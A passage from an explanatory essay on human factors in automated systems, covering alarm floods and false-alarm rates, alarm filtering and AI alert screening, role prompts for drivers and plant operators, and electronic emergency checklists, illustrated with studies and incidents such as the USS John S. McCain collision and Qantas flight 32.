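NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames the decisions, actions and failures to act of the people and organisations involved, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. That is partly fair, because callers gave the operators several useful clues. But the operators didn't know that their alarms had failed, which would have given them a good reason to believe the callers. The alarm software had failed before, so the company had reason to install a monitor for it.

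### Alarm floods

A working alarm system can also overwhelm its operator. When a pump stops, pressure, flow and temperature may all leave their normal ranges within a minute, and each can set off several alarms. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an *alarm flood*, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

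The best-known guidance is *Alarm Systems*, Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), whose fourth edition appeared in 2024. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the rates from the 1999 guidelines. In normal running, the goal is less than one alarm per ten minutes, while two are manageable and five are probably too many. In the first ten minutes after an upset, fewer than ten are manageable and more than 20 are hard to cope with. Dunn and Sands give matching figures for normal running: fewer than six an hour is very likely acceptable, 12 is about the most an operator can manage, and more than 30 is very likely too many.

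Many plants have exceeded these rates by a wide margin. HPOG compares a recommended average of 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 900 to 2,000, and a recommended peak of ten in ten minutes with actual peaks of 180 to 350. At 350, a new alarm arrives every 1.7 seconds. Other plants do better. Chemical Processing also reports a study of 37 operator consoles that found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. However, a plant can have a low average and still have floods of alarms. A plant with 144 alarms in a day meets the recommended average even if 100 of them arrive in the same ten minutes.

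The evidence for these limits is modest. Honeywell (2005) cites two modelling analyses that supported the limit of ten alarms after an upset, based on what is known about human mental capacity. Dunn and Sands acknowledge that not everyone agrees with the figures and that the right rate depends on the process and the response. Ten alarms that each need one click are easier to handle than ten that each need a phone call.

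*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ranking alarms by importance helps operators. The researchers recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87. One group of 22 had unranked alarms and another of 23 had ranked ones. The groups' error rates did not differ significantly in two scenarios without a flood of alarms. In the third scenario, operators had to spend 18 minutes keeping a reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms, and the group with ranked alarms made fewer errors (p = 0.034).

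That group also had longer "response times" in the flood. Longer was better in this scenario because the measure was how long operators kept the temperature under control. The researchers ran about 30 comparisons between the two groups, enough for one or two to look significant by chance. The result is encouraging but needs repeating with experienced operators.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report observations from the same experiment in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told the operators to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but the other alarms drew all of them away.

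### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if faults are rare. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the detector catches 99% of faults but raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks, it catches 99 of the 100 faults and raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 healthy checks. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are real.

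In general, if *p* is the share of checks with a fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When faults are rare, the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, and improving detection from 99% to 100% would barely change the result. The table compares the original detector with one that has a higher threshold and one that requires two sensors to agree.

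| Setting, per 100,000 checks | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Higher threshold: 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| Two independent sensors must agree | 98 | 2 | 10 | 91% |

The improvement in the last row depends on the sensors' errors being independent. Two chlorine sensors of the same make, cleaned on the same day, may well drift together. If only one drifts, as at the waterworks, a rule that both must agree would suppress the correct alarm from the other.

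With the original detector, a person who ignored every alert would be right ten times out of eleven. People who learn this from experience may respond late or not at all. Sigvardt and colleagues cite studies from intensive care in which up to 80–90% of alerts needed no action, and staff became desensitised and responded late to real deterioration.

The higher threshold is better only if it improves people's response enough to make up for the extra faults it misses. The original detector catches 99 faults and the less sensitive one catches 90, so the original leads to more handled faults only if staff respond to its alerts at least 91% as often. If they responded to 95% of alerts at the higher threshold, they would have to respond to more than 86% at the original one for the original to do better, even though ten in eleven of its alerts are false. This comparison treats all missed faults as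 equally bad. Where a missed fault could kill someone and checking an alert takes seconds, many false alarms may be worth tolerating.

Hospital staff could also start by deciding how many alerts they can handle. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for an AI warning system in intensive care, calls this limit an alert budget. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, which gives 120 chances to raise an alert. An alert rate of 5% means six alerts a day, and if only 20% are useful, about five of the six need no action. If staff will accept at most two alerts a day, the rate must stay below 1.7%. Someone still has to work out how many patients the system would miss at that rate.

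### Delays, grouping and suppression

Engineers can remove some false alarms without making the detector less sensitive. A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly, which is called *chattering*. Dunn and Sands mention systems with more than 100,000 chattering alarms a day. One remedy is a *deadband*, which keeps the alarm active until the reading has moved clearly back into the normal range. Another is an *off-delay*, which keeps the alarm active for a set time after the reading returns to normal. With an off-delay of 60 seconds, a cluster of repeated alarms becomes a single alarm, and the first warning still arrives on time. An *on-delay* holds back the first warning until the fault has lasted a while, which leaves less time to respond.

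Grouping combines alarms that probably share a cause, so the operator sees "pump 3 stopped" instead of 15 separate readings. But an unrelated fault could end up in the same group and be overlooked.

Suppression hides an alarm completely. This makes sense for a pump that staff have deliberately switched off, and Dunn and Sands cite a survey in which about 30% of long-standing alarms came from equipment not needed at the time. They distinguish three methods of suppression. Built-in logic can suppress an alarm, an operator can temporarily *shelve* it while the system controls when it returns, or staff can take it out of service through an administrative procedure. Out-of-service alarms can stay hidden for years, and plants often discover uncontrolled suppression only after an accident occurs without an alarm.

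Sigvardt and colleagues measured how much filtering could reduce alerts, using 8,372 hours of data from 98 patients who wore sensors at home after leaving a hospital in Copenhagen. Without filtering, the system would have raised a median of 74 alerts per patient per day. Removing faulty signals reduced this to 67, and fixed rules that combined how bad a reading was with how long it lasted then reduced it to 5. For example, blood oxygen of 92% or less had to last an hour to trigger an alert, while 80% or less had to last only a minute.

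Three patients had a serious medical event during monitoring or within a day of its end. Without filtering, the system would have raised 17, 22 and 34 alerts in the 24 hours before these events. The filters cut the alerts to 0, 3 and 8, so one patient would have had no alert before the event. Three cases are too few to judge the filters, and many of the removed alerts may have been unrelated to the events. The researchers acknowledge that their study cannot show whether the filters keep the alerts that matter.

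### AI that filters or ranks alarms

Machine learning might produce better alerts than fixed rules by learning which patterns come before real trouble. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* compared forecasting methods on intensive-care records and simulated the alarms each would raise. The best method, a neural network, produced 38.4% fewer false alarms than simple thresholds but missed 15.4% of real events. The simulation did not include clinicians' responses, so it can't show whether patients would get help sooner.

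*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a prototype language-model agent for monitoring industrial machinery. In 20 tests on mostly healthy signals, the agent raised one false alarm and one redundant alarm. That is a false alarm rate of 5%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. Even at 5%, 1,000 checks would produce about 50 false alarms. In a separate experiment on data with more frequent faults, 75% of the agent's alarms were meaningful.

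People also have to notice and use what the AI system recommends. One group in the formaldehyde experiment had an AI assistant that suggested how to respond to alarms. Amazu and colleagues observed that several participants did not immediately notice its suggestions and that participants frequently forgot to acknowledge them. Some stopped using the assistant when its advice seemed to conflict with the on-screen procedures. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, by Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, reports that decision support in a simulated control room could improve performance and reduce mental workload, but that operators' situation awareness tended to fall. Operators who are less aware of the situation may respond poorly to alarms when the assistant is wrong.

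Training data is another obstacle. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* found in 2025 that no public dataset recorded whether hospital alarms had led to treatment. Without such records, a model may learn which readings are unusual but not which alarms staff needed. In computer security, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies of AI that screens alerts and found persistent gaps in testing under real working conditions.

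Meanwhile, hospitals can make better use of existing alarm settings. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research finding that nurses often rely on default alarm limits instead of adjusting them to the patient. The review also cites a study in which training nurses to set individual limits reduced false alarms and alarm fatigue.

An AI filter also adds a new way for alarms to stop unnoticed, because if it wrongly blocks every alarm, the screen looks the same as when the plant is running normally. The regular test alarm should therefore go through the filter to reach the operator, who should also be able to open a list of the alarms the filter has held back.

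## Telling operators what role they now hold

When the process engineer acknowledges the chlorine alarm at 2:14 am, she may not know whether she is now in charge of dosing or advising a shift operator who is about to return from the pump hall. She also may not know whether the software has stopped adjusting the dose or is still adding chlorine. One message on her screen would answer both questions: "You are in charge of dosing. The software is still running the pump."

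A role prompt tells operators what role they now hold. In experiments, clear role prompts have helped people answer questions about their responsibilities. There is much less evidence on whether they help people act in an emergency, and some of it is discouraging.

### What a role prompt has to convey

A full role prompt covers who or what has control, which tasks the operator now has, which tasks the operator may stop doing, and what has just changed. A lamp labelled AUTO shows only who or what has control. The table gives invented examples of full prompts for two cases.

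| What to convey | A car switching to Level 3 | The waterworks at 2:14 am |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what has control | "The car is driving." | "The software is running the pump. You can override it." |
| The person's tasks | "Take over when the car asks." | "Decide on the chlorine dose." |
| What the person may stop doing | "You may look away from the road." | "The control room is handling all other alarms." |
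| What has just changed | "Until now you were supervising." | "Dosing passed to you from the shift operator." |

Without the third line, the engineer might try to deal with every alarm in the plant as well as the chlorine. The last line is for people who already had a role, because a driver who glances at "The car is driving" can't tell whether that has just changed.

The German Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute (BASt) reduces the SAE levels of automation to three roles. The person is a "driver" at Levels 1 and 2, a "user" at Level 3, and a "passenger", who may sleep, at Levels 4 and 5. Three roles are easier to remember than six levels, although "user" could describe someone at any level.

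### Clear names and reminders

Czupi and Shi (2025), two BASt researchers, tested whether people could learn these roles from a car's display in *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*. They recruited 37 BASt employees from outside the automotive engineering division. All participants first read BASt's explanation of the roles, then watched short videos of a dashboard display for seven systems, ranging from adaptive cruise control to a Level 4 system and two kinds of remote operation.

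For 19 participants, the systems had descriptive names such as "Assisted Mode" and "Automated Mode", and most gave a short reminder when they switched on. The reminder was "Please supervise and correct" at Level 2 and "You may disengage, remain available for takeover" at Level 3. The other 18 participants saw the same icons and colours, but the systems had names in the style of car advertising, such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot", and gave no reminders.

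The group with clear names and reminders answered 73% of the questions about their role correctly, compared with 50% in the other group. They also did better on questions about who was driving (68% against 53%) and how they could behave (68% against 51%). The advantage seemed especially large for a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Czupi and Shi suggest that people find it counterintuitive to let go of the wheel and still be responsible for driving.

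The display made no clear difference to how well participants could tell which of six activities, such as napping or watching a film, each system allowed. The groups scored 53% and 44%, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.19), though a study this small could have missed a real improvement. But "remain available for takeover" leaves drivers to work out whether they may nap. The groups were about equally sure of their answers overall, at 3.14 and 3.04 out of 5, although one had got half the role questions wrong.

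Czupi and Shi changed the names and added the reminders at the same time, so we can't tell from their results which change helped. The advertising-style names were also in English, while the participants were German. More importantly, nobody was driving, and the researchers measured answers to questions, not speed or behaviour. The videos did include a takeover request, the message closest to an emergency, but 17 of the 18 people with the vaguer display understood it. The study is decent evidence that wording improves understanding in calm conditions, which is roughly what Czupi and Shi meant to test before a study on the road.

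### Symbols, sounds and timing

Czupi and Shi report that Tinga and colleagues compared two driver displays in 2022. One used emoticons to show how reliable the automation was, and the other showed which tasks the driver had to do or was allowed to do. People found the reliability display easier to understand and use, but the task display gave them a clearer idea of what they were allowed to do. Czupi and Shi's reminders did not clearly improve that kind of knowledge, so a role prompt may need to name the permitted activities.

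Symbols take up less room than sentences and need no translation, but Erhardsson and Lidander (2020) concluded that a symbol alone was not enough to communicate responsibility. For *Who's in charge?*, their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, they tested two sets of symbols in an online survey with 101 responses. One set put the word "driver" under a symbol for the car to show that the car was now the driver, but many respondents commented that they associated the word with a human. The other set used a ring to show how control was divided. Respondents understood the symbol for manual driving, but only 9% took the one for full automation to mean that they could lie back and relax. One respondent could see that the car and the driver each handled part of the driving, but asked, "what parts?"

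Sound isn't reliable either. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) describes an earlier road study by Wilson and colleagues in which drivers accidentally switched off the automation and didn't notice, even though a sound accompanied the change on the display. Speech could at least name the new role, and Czupi and Shi cite research suggesting that people may prefer spoken reminders to written ones.

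Czupi and Shi's reminders appeared once, just after a system switched on. An operator who looks away at that moment misses such a message, but operators soon stop noticing a permanent label. It seems sensible to combine a label that always shows the current role with a separate message when the role changes. They also suggest repeating the reminder when a driver's behaviour doesn't fit the role, but they have not tested this.

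### Cars with several modes

Role changes are a common source of mode confusion, because a driver can take back part of the driving without meaning to take back the rest. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) asked 838 people online who would control speed and steering after the driver intervened. Most understood that braking made them responsible for speed and that turning the wheel made them responsible for steering. Respondents disagreed about who controlled speed after the driver turned the wheel and who steered after the driver pressed the accelerator. Their expectations also differed from how commercial Level 2 cars behave. A message such as "You are steering, the car still controls speed" would remove the doubt for drivers who read it.

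The road study by Kim and colleagues tested how drivers respond to such changes in traffic. Sixteen people drove a modified Volvo on a highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes, with a Level 2 system, a simulated Level 3 system and manual driving. A person hidden in the back seat drove the car to simulate Level 3. The researchers had explained both systems beforehand, but five drivers still took their hands off the wheel, or nearly off, at Level 2, where they had to keep them on. Three drivers, who may have included some of those five, kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3, where they could let go.

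Three drivers were also unsure which mode they were in after their first takeover request. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, the mode they had used before, but it had switched to manual. A driver who makes this mistake might wait for the car to follow a bend when it is no longer steering itself. In the online survey, people tended to expect manual driving after a takeover request, so no single rule will match everyone's assumptions.

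The Gothenburg drivers used an older display for one half of the trip and, for the other, a redesign meant to make their current responsibilities more explicit. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, counted 10 cases of mode confusion with the old display and 15 with the new one. Eight drivers produced all 25 cases, and the study wasn't designed to compare the displays, so the higher count doesn't show that the redesign made things worse. Still, plenty of confusion remained with the more explicit display. Novakazi and colleagues attributed nearly all of the confusion to drivers not understanding what each system was for. Some drivers came with firm beliefs, like the one who said, "I consider myself responsible 100% of the time."

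Twice, both times with the old display, drivers responded to a takeover request by moving their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons that would give them control. They assumed they had been holding the wheel in the wrong place. To avoid this, a takeover request has to look and sound quite different from a reminder to hold the wheel. Czupi and Shi's clear display used "Please drive yourself!" for the request and "Hands on the steering wheel!" for the reminder, and all 19 participants who saw it understood both.

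### Two consoles on the USS *John S. McCain*

When a system has several operators, a prompt on one person's screen can leave a colleague with an outdated idea of who is doing what. On 21 August 2017, the helmsman of the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* was controlling both steering and speed as the ship entered the busy Singapore Strait. According to the Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, at 5:19 am the captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble and ordered a second sailor, at the next console, to take over the speed. In making the change, the crew accidentally moved the steering to the second console as well.

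The helmsman reported that he could no longer steer. The transfer had also centred the rudder. He had been holding it slightly to the right to stay on course, so the ship began to drift left. The captain ordered the ship slowed, but the second sailor reduced power only on the left side, because the two throttles were no longer linked. The right propeller shaft kept its speed for another 68 seconds and pushed the ship further left. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the crew regained steering from a station at the stern, too late to avoid the tanker *Alnic MC*. The ships collided at 5:24. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

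The steering had worked the whole time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) explains that the ship was running in a backup manual mode without the usual safeguard against accidental transfers. In this mode, any of four other stations could take the steering through a drop-down menu, according to the Navy's report (quoted in Paradies, 2017). The helmsman did not have to agree to the transfer.

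The consoles did show which station was steering, but when ProPublica built a replica from manuals and photographs for *How we reconstructed the flawed navigation controls*, it found that this setting was very easy to miss. The crew needed a message on both consoles and in front of the captain, such as "Steering has moved to the lee helm" (the second console). The helmsman would then have known why his controls had stopped working. Requiring the second sailor to accept the steering aloud, as the Boeing captain did over Germany, might have exposed the mistake even sooner.

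Other NTSB findings, listed in the boating magazine PassageMaker, suggest that a message might not have been enough. A helmsman who reads that the steering is at another console still has to know how to get it back. The crew could have restored steering by pressing an emergency override button, and would then probably have avoided the collision, but nobody pressed it. The written procedures did not explain how to move control between stations, training had not ensured that the crew could do it, and the sailor at the second console was acutely fatigued. The NTSB gave the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause.

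The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. It noted, in a passage quoted in Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, that mechanical throttles give an operator immediate feedback by touch. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes motorised switches and knobs that also move by themselves when the state of the system changes. A control could also resist being used when it has no authority. This might alert someone who isn't reading the screen, though a helmsman could mistake a locked wheel for a jammed one. The idea is still only a concept with early prototypes.

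### Knowing the role and acting on it

Some drivers know they must supervise, watch the road as instructed and still do nothing. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments, using automation that was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent these crashes either.

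The 28% is the share who crashed among 76 of the 106 drivers. *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a set of slides by one of the researchers (Ljung Aust, 2020), gives the same split of 21 who crashed and 55 who did not. With this many drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. The figure does not measure how much the reminders helped, because some of the 55 might have crashed without them. But it does show that drivers who have been told to supervise, and are visibly doing so, do not reliably step in.

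Victor and colleagues think these drivers had the wrong expectation. They saw the obstacle but did not understand that they needed to act, presumably because the car had handled everything for half an hour. Of the six stages, they had passed the one of recognising the job as theirs but failed at understanding the situation. They would not have learned from "Please supervise and correct" that the car was about to hit something. "Brake now" would have made that clear, but a car that can detect the obstacle well enough to show that message can probably brake by itself.

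*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Dutch research organisation TNO, gives a broad account of mode confusion in which people may misread what the system is doing, misunderstand how it works in general, or fail to see how dangerous its limits are. A role prompt mainly corrects a mistaken belief about the current mode, so someone who knows the mode may still wrongly think that automatic braking reacts to every kind of obstacle.

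Drivers can also ignore a role they understand. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, imagine a driver at Level 2 who answers a text message from their spouse. The driver may believe the car is at Level 3, or may know it isn't and text anyway. A confused driver can also do the right thing by luck or habit. Researchers who only watch behaviour can't tell these cases apart. In Gothenburg, for example, some of the drivers who let go of the wheel may have been testing the system, and in two of the eleven recorded cases the driver's hands were hovering close to the wheel.

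A prompt may help a driver who is mistaken about which mode the car is in, but a driver who is texting on purpose already knows what it would say and could find another reminder a nuisance. Erhardsson and Lidander interviewed ten regular users of Level 2 systems, who often described the car's instruction to keep their hands on the wheel as advice. For drivers who expect the car to cope, Victor and colleagues recommend either automation that doesn't rely on the driver at all or a design that makes it unmistakable that the driver has to lead. A line of text is unlikely to make the driver's role that clear if the car steers faultlessly for half an hour.

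### A role without the means to perform it

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a November report on drone swarms in disaster response, proposes that interfaces make the operator's current role clear, for example with "you are now acting as gatekeeper". The proposal comes from a literature review, and Longo calls such design suggestions working hypotheses.

Swarm operators particularly need to be told their current role, because researchers are developing systems that take over tasks when measurements of brain activity, heart rate or eye movements suggest that the operator is overloaded. An operator's role could then change without any action on their part. Longo argues that operators must be able to understand why the division of work has shifted, and to contest or override it. "Gatekeeper" may be a poor label here because, like "driver" in the Chalmers survey, it leaves people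 to guess the tasks involved. "The swarm will not search a new area until you approve it" is longer but harder to misread.

Longo also warns that organisations tend to turn their oversight rules into prompts and confirmation boxes. Operators may then keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt the system, disagree with it or read the situation differently. In Flemisch and colleagues' terms, their responsibility would exceed their ability. The label "gatekeeper" might also make them easier to blame afterwards.

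Software can check some of this before the prompt appears. If the engineer's laptop has no connection to the pump, the alarm system should tell her that she can't control the pump from home and pass the role to someone who can, instead of telling her that she is in charge of dosing. Software can less easily judge whether an operator has enough time and information, so the organisation has to find out in exercises, by having operators refuse the system's proposals and seeing whether it stops.

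## Showing operators the next steps

Suppose the process engineer can reach the chlorine pump from home and knows she is in charge of dosing. She may still be unsure how to run it by hand, since she last did so two years ago. An action prompt would show her the steps in order: set the pump to manual, enter the fixed safe dose, and ask the control room to test a water sample. In simulated emergencies, people with prompts like this usually leave out fewer steps. They seldom start sooner, though, and a prompt written for a different emergency can lead them to take the wrong steps.

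### How an airliner's checklist works

On a Boeing 777 or 787, sensors identify many emergencies. If an engine's oil pressure falls, a warning message appears with a small symbol that shows there is a checklist for that fault. A pilot presses a button to open the checklist. If the sensors can't detect an emergency, the pilot has to recognise it and choose the checklist from a menu.

The steps then appear in order. If a step involves a switch that the aircraft can sense, the line turns green once the switch is in the right position. The pilot ticks off other steps by hand. Some lines are questions, such as whether the pressure is still low, and the answer determines which steps follow. If a step belongs to the landing, the software moves it to the landing checklist, so nobody has to remember it until then. A pilot who stops halfway to answer the radio can also see where to resume, which is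 harder on paper.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two pilots usually divide the work. The *pilot flying* controls the aircraft continuously, while the *pilot monitoring* watches the systems, identifies faults and operates the switches. So the pilot monitoring does most of the checklist. Both pilots confirm steps that are hard to undo, such as cutting off fuel to an engine, because shutting down the healthy engine could be worse than the original fault.

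### Separate screens for separate roles

Geneva University Hospitals developed InterFACE, a set of linked screens for teams resuscitating a child whose heart has stopped. *Impact of a shared decision-making mHealth tool* (Ehrler, Sahyoun and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version, in which one person records events on a tablet and the whole team sees the procedure on a wall screen. A blinking red line surrounds the current step, and finished steps turn grey.

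The newer InterFACE-AR adds augmented-reality headsets, which overlay text on the wearer's view of the room. *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system* (Cheng, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) lists what each person sees.

| Role | Display | What it shows | What the person must enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader | Headset | The procedure, current and next tasks with timers, drug reference, list of treatable causes | Nothing |
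| Medication nurse | Headset | Drugs to prepare, with doses already calculated | A button press when a drug is ready |
| Documenting nurse | Tablet | The procedure and the current stage of care | Patient data and every completed task |
| Everyone else | Wall screen | The procedure, timers, current and next tasks, what the team has done | Nothing |

Everyone's prompts depend on the documenting nurse's entries. If the nurse is fifteen seconds late in recording that chest compressions have resumed, a timer that starts from that entry will run fifteen seconds late for the whole team.

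Ehrler and colleagues do not seem to have reported results from the trial they planned for the original version, which they had intended to start enrolling in late 2020. Tundra Space's *Impact of a mHealth Supportive Tool on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation' Situational Awareness*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives 31 January 2026 as the completion date, but the entry was still marked "not yet recruiting" when last updated in August 2025. Results from a separate trial of InterFACE-AR came out in May 2026.

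### Fewer missed steps

In the best-known trial of emergency checklists, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated crises. The motive, according to Harvard Gazette's *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises*, was that surgical teams traditionally rely on memory when a patient's heart stops, whereas pilots pull out a checklist when an engine fails. Each team handled half its crises with checklists and half without. Teams missed 6% of the critical steps with checklists and 23% without them. Every team did better with the checklists, so a few weak teams can't account for the result.

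An interactive tablet app called PediAppRREST produced a similar improvement in children's resuscitation. In *Effectiveness of a Novel Tablet Application in Reducing Guideline Deviations* (2023), 100 teams of three junior doctors at Italian hospitals treated the same simulated patient. The researchers randomly assigned 32 teams to use the app, 35 to use a pocket card with the standard procedure, and 33 to work without an aid. On a 15-item checklist, teams with the app averaged 3.0 fewer departures from the guidelines than teams with the card (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.0) and 2.6 fewer than teams with no aid. The card therefore seems not to have helped. Neither the quality of chest compressions nor the leaders' workload differed significantly between the groups.

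A smaller trial had a more dramatic result. *An Advanced Cardiac Life Support Application Improves Performance during Simulated Cardiac Arrest* describes a phone app that leads doctors through the procedure with yes/no questions, timers and a list of common causes. Of the 24 junior doctors who used it, 12 (50%) revived the simulated patient, compared with 4 of the 22 (18%) who had a pocket card. A blood clot in the lungs had caused the arrest, and the researchers had programmed the patient to recover only if given a clot-dissolving drug, so doctors had to work out the cause and give the right drug in time. The app's list of causes may well have helped with that. With so few doctors, the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 55 percentage points.

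The same app did not clearly help leaders with a more basic problem, poor chest compressions. Actors on the team deliberately pressed the patient's chest too slowly and not deeply enough. The app reminded leaders about good technique and made the phone vibrate at the correct rate, but its users were not significantly better at correcting the actors. The researchers suspect that the doctors, who had had three minutes to try the app, were still learning it and may have tuned out its many notifications.

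A 2016 trial by Watkins and colleagues compared the same emergency instructions on paper and on a screen. Trainee anaesthetists managed 139 simulated crises, completing 52% of the expected steps from memory, about 58% with paper and about 60% with the screen. The difference between paper and screen was not significant. *Paper or screen, which is better?* (2017), a summary from Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC), notes that the trainees had no previous training in using such aids.

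Around a third of the trainees who had an aid chose not to use it, whichever format they had. If the electronic aid had no effect on the 29% who ignored it, its average benefit of 8 points would mean a benefit of about 11 points for those who used it. Those users would still have missed more than a third of the steps.

Watkins's result and the PediAppRREST result are compatible because Watkins changed only the format, while PediAppRREST replaced a static card with software that follows the case. Putting a page of instructions on a screen probably achieves little unless the software also finds the right page, shows which step the team has reached or reminds them when something is due.

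### Starting sooner

These trials give little reason to think that prompts reduce hesitation. *Augmented Reality–Guided Decision Support in Simulated Pediatric Cardiac Arrest* (Siebert, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the InterFACE-AR trial, which compared nine teams using augmented-reality guidance with nine using a pocket card. The augmented-reality teams gave the first dose of adrenaline after 97 seconds on average, against 114 seconds for the others. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40), and the data are compatible with anything from 51 seconds faster to 17 seconds slower. A larger trial might find a useful improvement.

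The guidelines call for repeat doses of adrenaline every three to five minutes, and a four-minute timer prompted the teams using InterFACE-AR. They gave 2 of 19 repeat doses outside that window, compared with 9 of 21 for the other teams. People seem to remember the first dose well enough but lose track of the time afterwards, and a timer is an obvious remedy.

Prompts can also delay an action if they don't allow for the time it takes to prepare. InterFACE-AR prompted teams to give an electric shock at the two-minute mark but did not remind them to charge the defibrillator beforehand. Experienced teams normally start charging it 15 to 20 seconds before that mark. Teams using the system tended to deliver the shock at about 2:15 to 2:20, probably because they waited for the prompt. Siebert and colleagues plan to add a charging reminder.

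Cheng and colleagues report that leaders did find the work easier with the system, rating their workload at 47 out of 100, compared with 62 for leaders using the card. Independent raters gave the teams using the system slightly higher marks for teamwork, 39.2 out of 54 against 35.8, but saw no difference in leadership. The medication nurses, who had to press buttons in mid-air while preparing drugs, reported no significant reduction in workload. The trial tested all the screens together, so it can't show which of them helped. Veeva's *Evaluation of the InterFACE-AR System for Cardiopulmonary Arrest* describes a plan to test the headsets and the wall screen separately and in combination.

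### The wrong checklist

Any prompt depends on a person or system first identifying the emergency correctly. St.Pierre, Luetcke and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of an electronic cognitive aid*, simulated a heart attack during a caesarean section at a German hospital. Ten anaesthetic teams had an electronic checklist and ten worked from memory. The checklist teams completed 93% of nine guideline tasks, against 69% for the others. All the checklist teams had the heart unit's phone number, which none of the other teams knew, but they called the unit no sooner (340 seconds against 295, p = 0.55).

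The 93% figure leaves out two of the ten teams with the checklist. Both diagnosed an amniotic fluid embolism, a different emergency, and carried out none of the critical steps for a heart attack. St.Pierre and colleagues excluded them as planned, because the trial tested treatment, not diagnosis. If those two teams are counted as having done none of the nine tasks, the score falls to 74%, barely above the 69% without a checklist. The checklist did not cause the wrong diagnoses, since teams were supposed to open it only after diagnosing the patient, but a hospital that buys such a system will also have teams that misdiagnose.

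The formaldehyde-plant experiment at the Politecnico di Torino produced similar mistakes. Two groups had paper procedures, a third had them on screen, and a fourth also had an AI assistant. Amazu and colleagues saw participants open the wrong procedure because they misread the name of an alarm. Some in the group with unranked alarms worked through the wrong procedure, found it didn't help and had to start another.

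As a remedy, they suggest letting operators double-click on an alarm to open its procedure. This would save searching and prevent mix-ups between similar names, although an operator who clicks on a minor alarm will still get the procedure for a minor problem. They also recommend using exactly the same names in the procedure and on the display. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) identifies mismatches between the two as a central source of human error in these control rooms.

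### Fifty minutes of checklists on Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing, cutting wires and hydraulic lines and puncturing fuel tanks. The aircraft's display ranked the failures and showed a procedure for each, but there were dozens, and new ones appeared as the crew cleared the old. The crew took about 50 minutes to work through them.

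The designers had written each procedure for one fault in an otherwise sound aircraft. One displayed procedure was to move fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance. Fuel was already leaking from the left wing, and the crew decided not to move any because they couldn't be sure that the tanks and pipes were intact. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later described asking which systems still worked rather than which had failed. The crew landed in Singapore nearly two hours after the failure, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt.

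Qantas 32 had unusual advantages. Five pilots were on the flight deck, including two extra captains there for a routine check, and the aircraft remained controllable long enough for them to discuss each step. Two pilots with a spreading fire could not have spent 50 minutes on checklists. They would need to know which few steps could not wait, and ranking faults one by one does not necessarily show that.

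### Steps that rely on broken equipment

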